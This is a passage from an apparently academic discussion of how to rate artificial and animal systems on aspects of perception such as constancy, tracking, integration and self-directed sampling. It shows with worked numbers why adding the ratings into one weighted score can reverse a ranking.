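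Systems are difficult to compare when the tests must suit each one's domain. Meertens and colleagues want testers to adapt tasks to each system, as psychologists do when they test whether different species can pull a string to get food. They acknowledge that psychologists still debate whether the adapted tasks measure the same ability. The problem is surely worse when one system is a mechanical gripper and another reads scans. Meertens and colleagues don't specify the concrete tasks and measures, and their profiles are hypothetical, so we don't yet know how well the method works on real systems that differ this much.

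They do report an earlier experiment on a swarm of robots that moved goods. In some trials the robots knew only which quarter of the area a box was in, and in others they knew its exact location. Similarly, in some trials the robots could only detect their own faults, and in others they could also diagnose them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient, so we would have picked the wrong swarm if we had predicted efficiency by adding up each swarm's ratings.

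The dimensions also need firmer definitions. *Can awareness be fairly evaluated across artificial systems?*, a conference abstract presenting the same proposal, relates agentive awareness to information about goals, intentions and the effects of actions. Recognising which actions are possible is different, since a robot might recognise that it can push a door without knowing what will happen if it does.

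Awareness also differs from perception. Meertens and colleagues count tracking one's location by GPS as basic spatial awareness, yet a robot could do this without perceiving anything around it. Their five dimensions also leave out constancy, which Burge treats as central to perception. We therefore have to take the aspects of a perception profile from theories of perception.

### A procedure for perception

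A perceptual profile is a separate rating of a system on each of several aspects of perception, without a total. We can produce one in five steps:

1. Name the subject, the thing perceived and the account of perception. "Does the robot perceive?" is too vague to test. It is better to ask whether the whole robot, including its rangefinder, perceives people's heights in Burge's sense. We could instead choose the camera or the whole fleet as the subject, and distances or faces as the thing perceived, and we might get a different answer each time.

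2. Choose the aspects before seeing any results. The account of perception will suggest some of them. Burge's suggests constancy, Matthen's suggests placing things in relation to oneself, and O'Regan and Noë's suggests predicting how movement will change what one senses. Meertens and colleagues require dimensions to come in degrees, differ from each other and help to explain what a system does, and these are sensible requirements here too. If two aspects turn out to rise and fall together in every system, we may be measuring the same thing twice.

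3. Gather evidence from behaviour and, where possible, from inside the system. We can change the thing itself and see whether the response changes, then change only the lighting or viewpoint and see whether the response stays the same. With access to the software, we can also find the state that seems to carry the information, alter it and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Outsiders often can't inspect a commercial system, in which case they have to rely on behaviour and accept more uncertainty.

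4. Rate each aspect and state the uncertainty. We first have to decide what 0 and 1 mean. For size constancy, 0 could mean no correction for distance and 1 full correction. For tracking, we could use the share of successful trials. Suppose a robot keeps track of a hidden pedestrian in 12 of 20 trials, which gives a rating of 0.6. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 0.21, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. With the same success rate over 200 trials, the range would narrow to between 0.53 and 0.67. More trials can't tell us whether the test really measures tracking, so we should describe that doubt in words.

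5. Report the profile together with the choices behind it. A report on the robot might give its size constancy as 0.9 on flat ground and its tracking of hidden pedestrians as 0.6, with the range for each, and add that nobody has tested it in the rain. An untested aspect is not a 0, and neither is one that doesn't apply.

A rating of 0.6 for tracking measures how well the robot tracks, not how close it is to perceiving or how confident we are that it perceives.

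### What happens when we add up the ratings

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a profile is turned into one number. We rate an image model that answers questions about pictures and a cleaning robot that moves around a flat, scoring each from 0 to 1 on constancy and three other aspects. Tracking is following an object while it moves or disappears behind something else. Integration is combining information from different sources and using it throughout the system. Self-directed sampling is moving, or looking somewhere else, to find out more.

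| Aspect | Image model | Cleaning robot | Equal weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Tracking | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Integration | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Self-directed sampling | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the total is just the average. The image model gets (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.475 and the robot gets (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.525, so the robot comes out ahead. With the other weights, the totals are

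image model: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.62

cleaning robot: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.42.

Now the image model is well ahead, though neither system has changed. The order reverses even if we only raise the weight of constancy from 25% to just over 31% and divide the rest equally among the other three aspects.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how we divide up the aspects. Suppose we list constancy of size, shape and colour separately, and give each system the same rating for all three as it had for constancy. With equal weights on the resulting six aspects, the image model averages 3.7 / 6, or about 0.62, and the robot 2.7 / 6, or 0.45. The order has reversed again, only because we split one aspect into three.

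Anyone who reports a total therefore has to defend the weights. They can appeal to an account of perception. Someone who agrees with Burge has a reason to weight constancy heavily, while someone who thinks seeing is a skill of exploring has a reason to favour self-directed sampling. They can also appeal to a purpose. If we want a machine that finds dirt under the furniture, its ability to go and look matters more than whether it judges colours correctly in different light. This could justify a ranking of machines for cleaning, but not a ranking of how far they perceive.

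Even with agreed weights, a small difference in scores may only reflect error in the ratings. If each of the eight ratings has an independent standard error of 0.1, the difference between the two equally weighted averages has a standard error of about 0.07. The robot's lead of 0.05 is smaller than that.

### When no weights are needed

Sometimes we can rank two systems without any weights. Suppose a second cleaning robot scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. It does no better than the first on any aspect, and worse on constancy and self-directed sampling. If the weights are *w*₁ to *w*₄, the first robot's lead is

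*w*₁ × 0.1 + *w*₂ × 0 + *w*₃ × 0 + *w*₄ × 0.2,

which is positive whenever all the weights are positive. People with completely different views about what matters in perception can therefore agree on this ranking, provided that they accept the ratings and agree that more of each aspect is better.

Such agreement becomes rarer as we add aspects. If the ratings are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two systems is ahead on every aspect is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of aspects. This is one in two for two aspects, one in eight for four, and one in 512 for ten. The true chance will usually be higher because real ratings are often related; better hardware, for example, may improve several at once. Still, with a detailed profile we should expect many pairs of systems to have no ranking that everyone must accept.

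Rough agreement about the weights can also be enough. The image model leads the first robot by 0.6 on constancy, and its worst deficit is 0.8, on self-directed sampling. If constancy gets a share *c* of the weight, and all the rest goes to self-directed sampling, the image model is still ahead when

0.6 × *c* > 0.8 × (1 − *c*),

that is, when *c* is more than about 57%. Two people who both give constancy at least 60% of the weight will agree that the image model ranks higher, even if they disagree about everything else.

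### Applying the procedure to the six cases

For the six recurring cases, the evidence isn't good enough for numbers, but we can make a rough profile in words:

| Subject | Thing perceived | Constancy | Tracking | Integration | Self-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | the room's temperature | none | none | none | none |
| Number-plate camera | number plates | some | none | little | none |
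| Self-driving car | other road users | probably high | probably high | depends on its design | uncertain |
| Vision-language model in a chat | things in photographs | uncertain | weak | uneven | none |
| Text-only model in a chat | the limit on line length | untested | some | some | none |
| Jumping spider | prey and the routes to it | little tested | some | some | high |

The thermostat gets no credit for constancy because its metal strip responds only to its own temperature. If the sun shines on the strip, the thermostat will respond to a cold room as if it were warm. The number-plate camera gets some credit because it can produce the same characters for one plate at different distances and in different light. We would have to look inside to find out whether it represents the plate or only matches patterns of dark and light. It processes one photograph at a time, so it doesn't need to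 track anything.

For the self-driving car, integration depends on whether one planning system uses all the sensors or some of them control the brakes independently. The car changes its view by moving, but this is self-directed sampling only if it sometimes moves in order to see better. Creeping forward at a junction might be an example, though Stanbury's source describes this as a way to show other drivers what the car intends.

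The vision-language model's constancy is uncertain even though several models score highly on tests of it, because a model can answer some of the questions without using the picture. Its integration is uneven because information in the encoder sometimes doesn't affect the answer. The rating for tracking is based on models from the first half of 2025, which did badly on motion, and newer ones may do better. The same model connected to a camera it can turn is a different subject, and its rating for self-directed sampling may no longer be zero.

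How we rate the text-only model depends heavily on the thing perceived. We have something to rate for the limit on line length, because the model updates its count along the line and combines it with the limit and the length of the next word. For a banana on a user's desk, the model has only what the user writes about it, so we would be rating how well it understands testimony.

The spider's profile has gaps for a different reason. Researchers have tested its detours more thoroughly than its constancy, so we can't conclude that it has less constancy than a vision-language model. It rates high on self-directed sampling because it looks over possible routes before it sets off.

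### Does a profile avoid the question?

We can get a yes-or-no answer about whether a system perceives by combining its profile with a rule from an account of perception. In the invented example, if one account requires at least 0.5 on constancy, the image model passes and the cleaning robot fails. If another requires at least 0.5 on both tracking and self-directed sampling, the robot passes and the image model fails. If a third requires at least 0.5 on all four aspects, both fail. People who accept these ratings but still disagree about which system perceives are disagreeing about what perception is, and more tests of the two systems won't resolve that disagreement.

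A system could have high ratings and still perceive nothing. The camera with a rangefinder has nearly perfect size constancy, yet there are reasons to doubt that it perceives height. The ratings measure abilities that matter to perception, but we need an account of perception to say when those abilities amount to perceiving. If perceiving requires consciousness, for instance, no profile built from these four aspects can show that a machine perceives. McCarthy refused to consider objections that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does some further thing. His refusal makes sense for someone repairing a heating system, but not for someone deciding whether a machine perceives, because the further thing might be what perceiving consists in.

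Even if perception is all-or-nothing, saying only that a machine perceives leaves out most of what people need to know about it. An inspector deciding whether to allow delivery robots on the pavement, for example, needs to know how reliably they keep track of a child who runs behind a parked van, and whether they slow down when they lose track of the child.
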